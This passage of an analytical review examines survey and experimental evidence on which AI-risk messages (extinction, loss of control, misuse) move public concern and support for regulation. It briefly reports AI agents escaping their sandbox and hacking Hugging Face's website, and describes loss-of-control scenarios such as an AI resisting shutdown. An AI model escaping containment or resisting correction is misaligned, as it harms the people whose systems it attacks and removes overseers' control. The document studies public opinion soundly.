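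A randomised trial of willingness to act is a better guide. Social Change Lab, a UK-based group that studies social movements, planned message experiments in Britain and the US, with eight conditions each, in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its British trial, published in March 2026, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

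Extinction came last in two countries and under two quite different designs, so the result is harder to attribute to a quirk of MaxDiff. The ranking of jobs was less stable, coming first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but well behind the environment in the British trial. These results don't show whether extinction would still come last if the message explained how AI systems might escape human control, because "human extinction" again names only an outcome.

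Such warnings can worry people even if they do badly at getting them to act. Wilson, who argues for more public education about AI risk, ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Wilson based the article on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a huge company must hire an adult to run it and can't tell honest applicants from schemers. The analogy is an argument about misalignment. After reading the article, 52% of people were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The article was much longer than a MaxDiff message, which is a single sentence.

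Agreement with a statement is even easier to get. At the Harvard lecture on AI and extinction, Kestin and Soares found that 93% of the attendees who completed both surveys already agreed beforehand that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. These attendees had chosen to come, and their agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise. The surveys don't show how many would have taken an action such as signing a petition.

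### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. For instance, outrage over suicides linked to chatbots might lead lawmakers to require independent audits and safety tests before release, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could then apply the same rules to catastrophic risks too. The researchers compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

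Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could stall. Politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots or parental controls, which would satisfy the public but do nothing about bioweapons or rogue AI. An audit designed to protect teenagers wouldn't necessarily look for either danger. The researchers therefore want campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that the whole industry needs oversight.

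The researchers' other evidence against leading with extinction comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement on the subject, but the numbers were always low. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide" after news of Adam Raine's death. Search data are a crude measure of political interest, as the researchers admit, and a person worried about rogue AI might never type "extinction".

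In a 2026 online debate among people interested in AI safety, one argument against leading with extinction was a comparison of turnouts. About 300 people joined a London march that February by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre. The comparison is not quite fair, since signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. But the residents were also fighting something specific that they had a good chance of stopping, and they succeeded.

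One participant replied that they thought the arguments about extinction were wrong and would never join a movement devoted solely to it. They thought such a movement would help AI companies by adding to the hype about their products. They would, however, join a campaign against the harms already visible. Another participant asked which harms those were and what measures the first wanted against them. Such questions are difficult for a broad coalition because people who agree that AI is harmful may want quite different laws.

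Other evidence supports warning people about catastrophe. ControlAI, a campaign group with a staff of three, used such warnings to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Legislators in a briefing have more time to follow an argument than voters glancing at a slogan, so the best message may depend on the audience. Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent evidence in their experiments that talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms, which weakens one reason for avoiding it.

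The October 2025 test results may also be out of date. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic, warned in a post that AI could end humanity, and the post spread further than previous warnings. Fortune (2026) suggested that the public was readier to listen because AI agents from OpenAI had recently escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face. Growing anxiety about jobs and data centres may also have helped. For Americans who followed that news, AI escaping human control was no longer only a "diffuse or long-term" threat, and they might rank the same 18 messages differently today.

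Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers tests held in July and August 2026, just before Coxon's warning, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious concluded that one sequence of messages in favour of safety guardrails worked with all of them. The sequence starts with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face incident as an emerging problem, and then to future catastrophes, including those that humans cause. Loss of control comes before catastrophic misuse because there was already a real example of it. Small focus groups can't establish that the order made the difference, but they suggest an approach that the MaxDiff test could not examine because it compared messages individually.

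## Which danger worries people more when both are named?

Misuse worries more Americans than loss of control does. In September 2026, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about harm from autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Surveys in which people rate a long list of dangers also tend to show more worry about misuse, though the top-rated misuses are mostly fake videos, scams and surveillance, not bioweapons. These surveys measure worries people already have, so they don't show which argument would change more minds.

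### A direct choice between people and machines

The 52% and 33% come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Among those who picked one of the two dangers, about 61% picked people.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap. In a simple random sample of 1,000 adults, the 95% margin of error on such a gap would be about 6 points. Most people didn't put loss of control first, even though the poll followed public warnings about rogue AI and several incidents involving AI agents, which had made the risk unusually prominent in the news.

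However, the first option was broader than the second. "AI being used by humans" to harm humanity covers a terrorist with an engineered virus, a government that spies on its citizens, a gang that clones voices to steal money, and an army that buys killer drones. The alternative covers only agents that act autonomously. Someone who had never thought about bioweapons could easily have chosen the first option because of deepfakes. The question also didn't specify how bad the harm would be.

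A narrower question might produce a different split, but the direction is hard to predict. If the first option had been "terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon", people who worried mainly about surveillance or fraud would not have chosen it. Others might have switched to it because they find a specific attack more frightening than a general reference to harm.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The forced choice doesn't support "much", because a respondent who would rate misuse 9 out of 10 and rogue agents 8 counts the same as one who would rate them 9 and 1. More people lean towards misuse, but the typical lean could be slight.

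### Why most people can fear for human survival too

In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This is consistent with only 33% choosing autonomous agents when asked which danger worried them more, because a person could be very worried about both and still have to choose.

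The overlap must be large. Only 33% of adults chose autonomous agents and 14% chose neither danger, so even if everyone in both groups was concerned about human survival, they would account for only 47 of the 73 percentage points. The rest must be people who chose human misuse. At least a quarter of all adults, and so nearly half of those who put misuse first, therefore chose misuse and were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

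Some of the 73% may have been thinking of misuse, since an AI system that helps someone design a plague also threatens human survival. The whole figure therefore can't be counted as support for the loss-of-control argument.

### Why existing worry is a poor guide to persuasion

Suppose a woman rates her worry about misuse at 8 out of 10 and her worry about rogue AI at 5. An article about loss of control would raise her worry about rogue AI to 7, while an equally long article about bioweapons would raise her worry about misuse to 8.5. If she had to choose which danger worries her more, she would pick misuse before and after reading either article, even though the loss-of-control article would raise her rating four times as much.

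This is partly because the article on bioweapons told her little that was new. She already knew that criminals and hostile states adopt new technology. An argument about a less familiar danger has more room to change someone's mind. But a less familiar danger can also be harder to believe in, which would favour the misuse argument, and a poll of existing worries can't show which effect is stronger.

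Researchers could test persuasion by asking this question at the end of a survey experiment. If 33% of the control group chose autonomous agents, compared with 40% of those who had read a loss-of-control message, the message would have changed which danger some people chose. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take about 740 people per group. Researchers would also need people to rate each danger separately, because a message might raise fear of both, as Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest, and leave the choice unchanged.

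A forced choice also hides how little either danger may matter to people compared with other problems, since someone can answer sincerely and still rarely think about either. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that the public ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

### Ratings of many dangers

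When people rate each danger separately, they don't have to choose between them. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes one such study for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In October 2025, 403 people in the US rated 16 possible concerns about AI, in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked highest, followed by scams and authoritarian control. The table gives the concerns closest to the loss-of-control and misuse arguments.

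| Rank out of 16 | Concern | Relation to the two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Misuse, but not mass killing |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Misuse, but not mass killing |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misuse by governments or other powerful groups |
| 5 | Concentration of power | People gain too much power, with or without malice |
| 6 | Weaponized drones | Both: people deploy weapons that then kill without meaningful oversight |
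| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Gradual loss of control, without an AI that resists |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Closest to the loss-of-control argument |

The list had no item on bioweapons or terrorism, so the study doesn't show where the standard misuse argument would rank. People were most concerned about misuses already in the news. Of the top three, only authoritarian control resembles a catastrophe, and its harm is oppression, which people may weigh differently from a sudden attack that kills millions.

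Differences further down the list deserve less attention. Travis M. found a clear separation between the top three concerns and the bottom 12, but many neighbouring items had overlapping confidence intervals. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error on each average would be about 0.12, which is large when a dozen averages lie close together. Drones, in sixth place, and ceding control, in seventh, are effectively tied. Superintelligence ranked lower but still averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned" on the scale. Only the possibility that AI systems might suffer averaged below 2.

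The wording may have made superintelligence seem less worrying. Its short definition began with "the hypothetical scenario" and described an AI that would gain power to shape civilization, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The definition of scams gave examples such as faking the voice of someone the victim knows. Respondents therefore compared a crime that already happens with something labeled hypothetical. Some respondents saw a longer description of superintelligence, which added that one person might use it to control the world, so that version of the item also covered misuse.

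People who worried about scams were usually more worried than average about superintelligence too, so the public did not split neatly into those who fear misuse and those who fear the AI itself. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the ratings. This helps explain how the public can put misuse first and still be very anxious about AI's threat to human survival.

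The study also included a small randomized experiment in which half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern and half also saw a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concluded that more detail makes no meaningful difference, but the sample is too small to support that. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points for each rating and the reported correlations, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.17 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.31 points, a range that includes the 0.28-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment.

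A larger poll a year later asked about risk instead of concern. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13, 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The detailed results appear in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The share who saw a "high risk" was:

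- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the elimination of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for rising economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction

Hacking came first, but it doesn't clearly belong to either argument. "AI hacking secure computer systems" could mean a criminal using an AI tool or an agent breaking in without anyone's permission. The item on decisions is closer to loss of control, but the loss would come through dependence, as people gradually handed over their choices without any AI having to defy them. The item on extinction again describes a result without specifying its cause.

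A person can think extinction unlikely and still be concerned about it, which may explain why only 33% saw a high risk of extinction when 73% had been concerned about human survival two weeks earlier. In the earlier poll, 38% were "very concerned", which is closer to the 33%.

ABC News reported that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, but the Clearer Thinking study found no significant relationship between political views and overall concern. The two studies measured different things, and one used online volunteers, so the difference between their results doesn't prove that the issue became partisan between 2025 and 2026. Still, that difference gives campaigners a reason to test messages separately on each party, as does the fact that the weapons messages appealed to Trump voters in the MaxDiff test.

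### What earlier surveys add

People were already more worried about familiar misuses before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Of 13 problems that AI might create for governments and companies, respondents gave the highest priority to privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance, and fake or harmful content online. Like the top concerns in the Clearer Thinking study seven years later, most of these involve people using AI against other people.

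Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than the median human. Twelve percent of respondents expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. These respondents chose the most likely overall outcome of a particular technology, whereas those in the October 2026 survey rated extinction as one risk among several. The difference between 12% and the later 33% therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled.

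In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked registered US voters and AI experts to rate 18 risks separately for likelihood and impact. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more harmful than the experts did. Separate ratings are better than asking which danger is more concerning. Someone who thinks a terrorist attack using AI is four times as likely as an AI takeover, but that a takeover would be ten times as bad, could reasonably name either as more worrying, depending on whether they thought first about the odds or the consequences.

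### Did concern about loss of control collapse?

Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation wrote in November 2025 that concern about loss-of-control scenarios was "holding steady", at around 60% in various polls. In the 2026 online debate over extinction messages, however, the foundation was cited as having found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as warnings became more common. This claim was used to argue that the public was losing interest in the danger. Such a fall would suggest that the warnings were failing or even backfiring.

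Seismic Foundation's survey could not have measured a two-year fall by itself, because all its respondents answered in June 2025. The July 2025 report on the survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, covers more than 10,000 people in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. At least one of the two percentages must therefore come from another survey, which may have used a different question, different countries or different answer options. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite the foundation's report for their figure of about 60%. If 36% comes from the same survey, it presumably refers to a different question or counts only the stronger answers.

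What counts as "concerned" can easily produce a drop of this size. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, based on 1,509 US adults questioned in July and August 2025, the same answers support three quite different headlines:

| Answers counted as "concerned" | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely, very or somewhat concerned | 85% |
| Extremely or very concerned | 58% |
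| Extremely concerned | 31% |

An analyst who compared the second row with the third would see concern nearly halve, even though no one had changed their mind. The same could happen with the Quinnipiac question on human survival, where 73% were concerned but only 38% were very concerned. No one has shown that the supposed fall from 67% to 36% arose this way, but a change in the question or the cut-off is a more likely explanation than a collapse in concern that the foundation's own researchers missed.

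Verasight's phrase "loss of human oversight in AI use" could describe a hospital that lets software reject patients' claims. A person can object to that without believing that AI systems will ever resist being switched off, so the 85% is not a good estimate of how many people accept the loss-of-control argument.

Little evidence therefore supports the claim that concern halved. The evidence better supports steady concern until late 2025, but that conclusion also relies on a collection of polls. Confirming it would require asking similar samples the same question repeatedly.

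### The polls of autumn 2026

Concern was high a year later. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question measures belief in loss of control more directly than one about oversight or extinction, because it names the AI as the actor. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Nearly the same share wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

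It is harder to say whether concern had risen. The CBS question is about harm by AI models and the October question is about the government's priorities, so neither can be compared with the 60% from 2025 to show a trend. People could also want the government to keep AI under human control because they fear what a reckless company would do with it.

Surveys that repeat general questions about AI suggest that public opinion of it worsened before the autumn warnings. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. Gallup, which surveys attitudes to AI with Bentley University, also found that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, and that the shift was especially pronounced among young adults.

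In September, 53% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings about rogue agents had evidently not made people more pessimistic on this question. They may still have made people more afraid of losing control of AI, since a person can expect AI to be useful at work next year and dangerous to humanity later.

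## Which argument raises support for regulation more?

Nobody knows yet, because no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either a loss-of-control message or a misuse message and then asked them about policy. The closest is a student's experiment at the University of Oxford, but every warning in it contained both arguments. The warnings raised support for a federal AI regulator, though the most frightening one was not clearly more effective than the others. Polls show that most Americans already support rules against either danger, so the choice of argument may affect which rules people want more than whether they want any.

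### The Oxford experiment

Johanna Roniger ran the experiment for a master's dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The "fear" article covered only the dangers, the "hope" article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the "mixed" article moved from fear to hope.

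Participants reported the emotions they had felt while reading and then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). The fear article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants' estimates of how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years followed the same order. In the control group, 2% gave the highest risk rating, compared with 9% in the fear group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. The fear group was a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

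Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger modelled a question on a 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asking whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates the approval of medicines. All three articles raised support significantly above the control group's level. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant.

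Roniger also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, where the fear article had the strongest effect. People who reported feeling afraid were more likely to support a pause, and those who reported feeling hopeful were less likely. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more inclined than the control group to read about AI risks or bring them up in conversation over the next six months.

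Roniger's analysis suggests that the hope article did so well on the federal agency because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work and found the article more credible. These advantages made up for the article's weaker effect on fear, which was associated with greater support for regulation. This explanation is less certain than the comparison between the articles, because the articles were assigned at random, but readers' reactions to them were not. People who already wanted strict rules, for example, may have been more likely to report fear.

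Roniger wrote only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could have made an article more or less persuasive. She also acknowledges that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some of the significant results are due to chance.

### What the design can and can't show

Roniger's results can't show which argument raised support for regulation more, because all three articles included both. Suppose the passage on loss of control raised support for a federal agency by six percentage points and the passage on misuse raised it by two. Readers' support would rise by eight points on average, and it would rise by the same amount if the two effects were swapped. Comparing the articles with each other doesn't separate the effects either, because the articles differed in tone and in how much they said about solutions.

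The experiment shows that the message that raises perceived risk most need not raise support for regulation most. The fear article had a clear lead on perceived risk but no visible lead on support for the federal agency, though with only about 300 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in support. Even if a future test found that bioweapons frightened people more than rogue AI did, a message about bioweapons might not win more support for a regulator, because it would also have to persuade people that a regulator could help.

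Either argument could have the advantage there. Misuse calls for familiar measures, such as checking who buys dangerous materials, but a reader may think that terrorists will ignore any law. The loss-of-control argument focuses on a few large companies that officials could inspect. However, a reader who concludes that nobody could stop a superhuman machine may see little point in creating a regulator. Roniger's results give campaigners a reason to explain how the proposed regulation would work, whichever danger they start with.

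### Smaller and less direct experiments

Wilson's pilot study randomly assigned 100 people in the US to read one of four texts. Twenty were friends and relatives, and Wilson recruited the other 80 through Prolific. One text reported the views of worried experts. Another explained how an AI system that takes its goals literally might try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The other two were the article on superintelligence, which used an analogy, and a story about people gradually losing control. None was a misuse argument, though the text on experts mentioned malicious use in passing, so the study mostly compares ways of making the loss-of-control argument.

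About 80% of participants said reading had made them more supportive of federal regulation. For the superintelligence article, 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive. These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Wilson had no control group and asked people how the text had changed their views, so anyone who sensed the purpose of the study could easily give the answer they thought was wanted.

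The story about gradual loss of control did best, with an average change in support of 2.04 on Wilson's scale, and the text on literal goals did worst, with 1.60. These texts also ranked first and last for concern. In the Oxford result, by contrast, the most worrying article didn't produce the most support for an agency. But Wilson's ranking is very uncertain. If all four texts were equally persuasive, differences in support at least this large would arise about 40% of the time.

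A single sentence about the end of humanity seems to have little effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) randomly varied what people in a national survey read before they gave their views on developing, funding and banning AI. Among those who read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such statement. The sentence gave no cause for the catastrophe, and the survey took place before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

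In a randomized test of concern about AI risks, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that the most compelling story was one of misuse, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. Although it was set in the future, it beat stories taken from real news reports. The researchers did not describe a story about AI escaping human control. They also measured concern, which the Oxford experiment shows is an unreliable guide to support for a particular policy.

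### Why polls seem to favour loss of control

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US polling and research organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about rules for advanced AI. It published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the full question wording in *AI Toplines* (2026). At first sight, loss of control looks like the better argument for regulation in these results.

| Proposal | Danger in the question | Objection in the question | For | Against |
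|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | Loss of control, by implication | None | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed | Loss of control | None | 84% | 7% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they can control it | Loss of control | None | 82% | 8% |
| Compulsory tests before release, including for use as a weapon by bad actors | Misuse | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% | 13% |
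| A formal safety review before release | "Serious risks", without a cause | Red tape, slower innovation and too much government control | 65% | 19% |
| Government tests for help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks | Misuse | Slower development and too much government influence | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Both | Foreign influence and an advantage for China | 55% | 26% |

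The three loss-of-control proposals averaged 84% support, and the two misuse proposals averaged 65%. But respondents had read what critics thought just before answering the misuse questions, and not before answering the loss-of-control questions. The loss-of-control questions also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement. It is also easy to agree that Congress should address a serious risk when the statement doesn't specify what Congress would do or who would pay for it.

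The proposal for international standards got the least support of the seven, even though its question listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control among the reasons in favour. Naming loss of control therefore appears not to be enough to raise support above 80%. There is also no sign that naming bioweapons helps much. The formal safety review, whose question named no particular danger, got more support than one misuse proposal and less than the other.

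The institute tested some of its wordings on split samples, in which different respondents see different versions of a question. These samples still don't allow a comparison between the two arguments, because no two questions differ only in the danger they describe. The policy proposed and the objections raised also differ.

The results by party are also ambiguous. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of government tests of whether AI could help with bioweapons and other attacks, by 65% to 56%, while Democrats were slightly more likely to want Congress to address loss of control, by 87% to 82%. That resembles the MaxDiff test, in which messages about weapons appealed to Trump voters. However, 72% of each party supported tests to stop bad actors from weaponizing AI. Republicans may simply have been more comfortable with government testing under a Republican president.

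### How much room is left for support to rise?

Large majorities support regulation before they hear either argument. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 US adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to disclose safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. Gallup found that 97% of Americans agreed AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

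In the AP-NORC poll published in October, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans holding this view (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Only about half gave as much importance to promoting technological innovation, as Ortutay and Sanders reported. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September.

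Support this high creates a ceiling effect that makes the two arguments hard to compare. If 89% of a control group supports independent review, a message that persuades one in five of the others would raise support by only 2.2 points. A message that persuades one in ten would raise it by 1.1 points, and a researcher would need a very large sample to tell the two apart.

An argument has more room to raise support when the survey question is more demanding. Nearly everyone in Gallup's survey wanted rules of some kind, but only 54% thought the US government should create them for private companies, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set. A researcher could test whether either argument raises the share who want the government to write the rules. Offering answers such as "strongly support" would also leave more room than asking for a yes or no.

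How much priority voters give AI may be a better measure than whether they agree with regulation. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Among those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two. Either argument could therefore affect politics greatly without changing anyone's opinion of regulation, if it made people who already want rules care more about getting them.

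Researchers tested competing political narratives about AI and jobs in several countries. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action, such as signing petitions. An argument that raises support for regulation therefore may not increase pressure on politicians. These narratives were about the economy, though, and warnings of catastrophe might work differently.

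### Do the arguments favour different policies?

Someone worried about bioweapons might want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, as the signatories of the June 2026 open letter did, or want AI companies to limit who can use models that can provide detailed information about viruses. Someone worried about rogue AI might prefer a pause in development or a reliable way to shut systems down. DNA screening would do little to stop an AI system from evading its developers.

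Which argument appears more persuasive could therefore depend on the policy respondents are asked about. For example, a misuse message might raise support for DNA screening by eight points and support for a pause by one, while a loss-of-control message might raise support for a pause by six points and not change support for screening. The misuse message would then seem more persuasive to a researcher who asked only about screening, and less persuasive to one who asked only about a pause.

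Nobody appears to have tested separately how much each argument raises support for regulation. Roniger's experiment shows that a message can affect support for two policies differently, since the fear article raised support for a pause the most but had no clear lead in raising support for a federal agency. That article contained both arguments, so its success doesn't show that warnings about loss of control are the best way to build support for a pause.

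Some policies also fit both arguments. Tests before release can check whether a model helps with bioweapons and whether it tries to escape human control. Even an off switch is hard to classify. The AI Policy Institute's question didn't specify how the switch would work, and the institute notes that researchers apply the idea to anything from controls on specialised chips to cutting a data centre's power. Another version, cutting off users' access to a model, could stop a terrorist as well as a rogue system.

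An argument usually associated with loss of control can also support limits on weapons. In a University of Maryland survey that gave respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides, 74% favoured a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person's decision. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, including that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high. Support for the treaty was down from 81% in 2024, despite two years of rapid progress in AI. Because everyone heard the arguments on both sides, the survey can't show how much the one about control contributed to support.

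Support for a pause seems to depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the measures, which included guardrails to prevent both the creation of bioweapons and escape from human control.

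The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI is safe. That is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is a conditional ban on one kind of AI. Voters evidently like waiting for proof of safety, but most prefer compulsory safety measures when given that option.

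A loss-of-control message could raise support for a pause by ten points in an ordinary poll and still leave it far less popular than safety rules that address both loss of control and misuse. Campaigners who want a pause would have to show why such rules are inadequate, for example because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system controllable. A message that only described how terrible a rogue AI would be might lead people to support the safety rules instead.

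Party differences are larger for slowing AI down than for controlling it. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, even though similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritise human control. Asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. If a study of the loss-of-control argument measured only support for a pause, it might therefore miss Republicans whom the argument had persuaded to support other forms of control.

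### Does more worry lead to more support?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who considered AI a high risk were significantly more supportive of regulating it. The survey had 14,239 observations, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for differences in ideology, occupation, knowledge of AI and trust in government and technology companies.

This correlation doesn't prove that raising worry would raise support. People who follow the news closely might be both more worried and more in favour of rules, and no survey can adjust for every such difference. In the same analysis, people who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulation. Wanting regulation can also make people more worried, since someone who distrusts technology companies and wants them regulated may be quick to believe that their products are dangerous.

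People don't have to be worried about AI to support regulating it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, but 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control. So at least 28% wanted Congress to act without being more concerned than excited. The gap was wider among voters aged 18 to 34, of whom 41% were more concerned than excited and 77% wanted Congress to act.

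Worry isn't enough to make people support regulation either. Republicans in Roniger's experiment perceived more risk than other participants but were less supportive of regulation. Beliefs about what governments are already doing may also matter. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of how people's attitudes to AI are related, found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought current European Union efforts went far enough. Someone who fears AI-designed viruses but believes existing laws cover them has little reason to want new ones.

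Policy preferences can change even when perceived risk does not. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report a preregistered experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, some of whom used a generative AI tool. Using it didn't make people feel more at risk and gave them a more positive view of the technology, but it also made them more supportive of progressive social policy. Social policy is a different subject from AI safety law, but the result shows why researchers can't infer policy views from perceived risk.

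Even if surveys proved that worry about AI increases support for regulation, that would not show which argument raises support more. Most of these surveys measured concern about AI in general, which could come from fear of terrorists, rogue machines or unemployment. If a one-point rise in worry about bioweapons increased support twice as much as the same rise in worry about rogue AI, a question about overall AI risk would not detect the difference.

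## Does the loss-of-control argument sound like science fiction?

The loss-of-control argument sounds like science fiction to some people, but few of them give that as their reason for rejecting it. In 2023, Americans who disagreed with a warning about extinction from AI were far more likely to say that other problems mattered more, or that the danger wasn't close, than to mention films or fiction. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, the story of AI models that had escaped their test environment made catastrophe seem plausible, even though participants compared it to *Terminator*. People can also disbelieve warnings about misuse, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do so less often.

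### Three meanings of the objection

Someone who says that rogue AI sounds like science fiction may mean that it cannot happen, because machines only follow instructions or because somebody could always pull the plug. They may instead mean that AI might escape human control in a hundred years but not soon, because today's phones can barely take dictation. Or they may only mean that the story reminds them of a film, which doesn't tell us whether they believe it.

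Only "it cannot happen" and "it is far off" are dismissals, and they need different replies. Someone who thinks software does only what its programmers wrote needs an explanation or an example of misalignment. Someone who thinks the danger is a century away may accept that explanation and still want to know why anyone should act now.

A comparison with a film may need no reply, and some films make the argument quite well. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of its crew because it sees them as a threat to the mission, which is a fair picture of misalignment. *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks come to life and attack people, is less helpful. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, was describing an event that had just taken place, so the comparison can't have been a denial. A pollster who offered "it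 sounds like science fiction" as an answer would count people who are dismissing the argument together with people who aren't.

### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

The best evidence on how often people raise the objection comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, published the statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific and asked whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% (342 people) disagreed. The researchers sorted their explanations by theme, sometimes counting one explanation under several themes.

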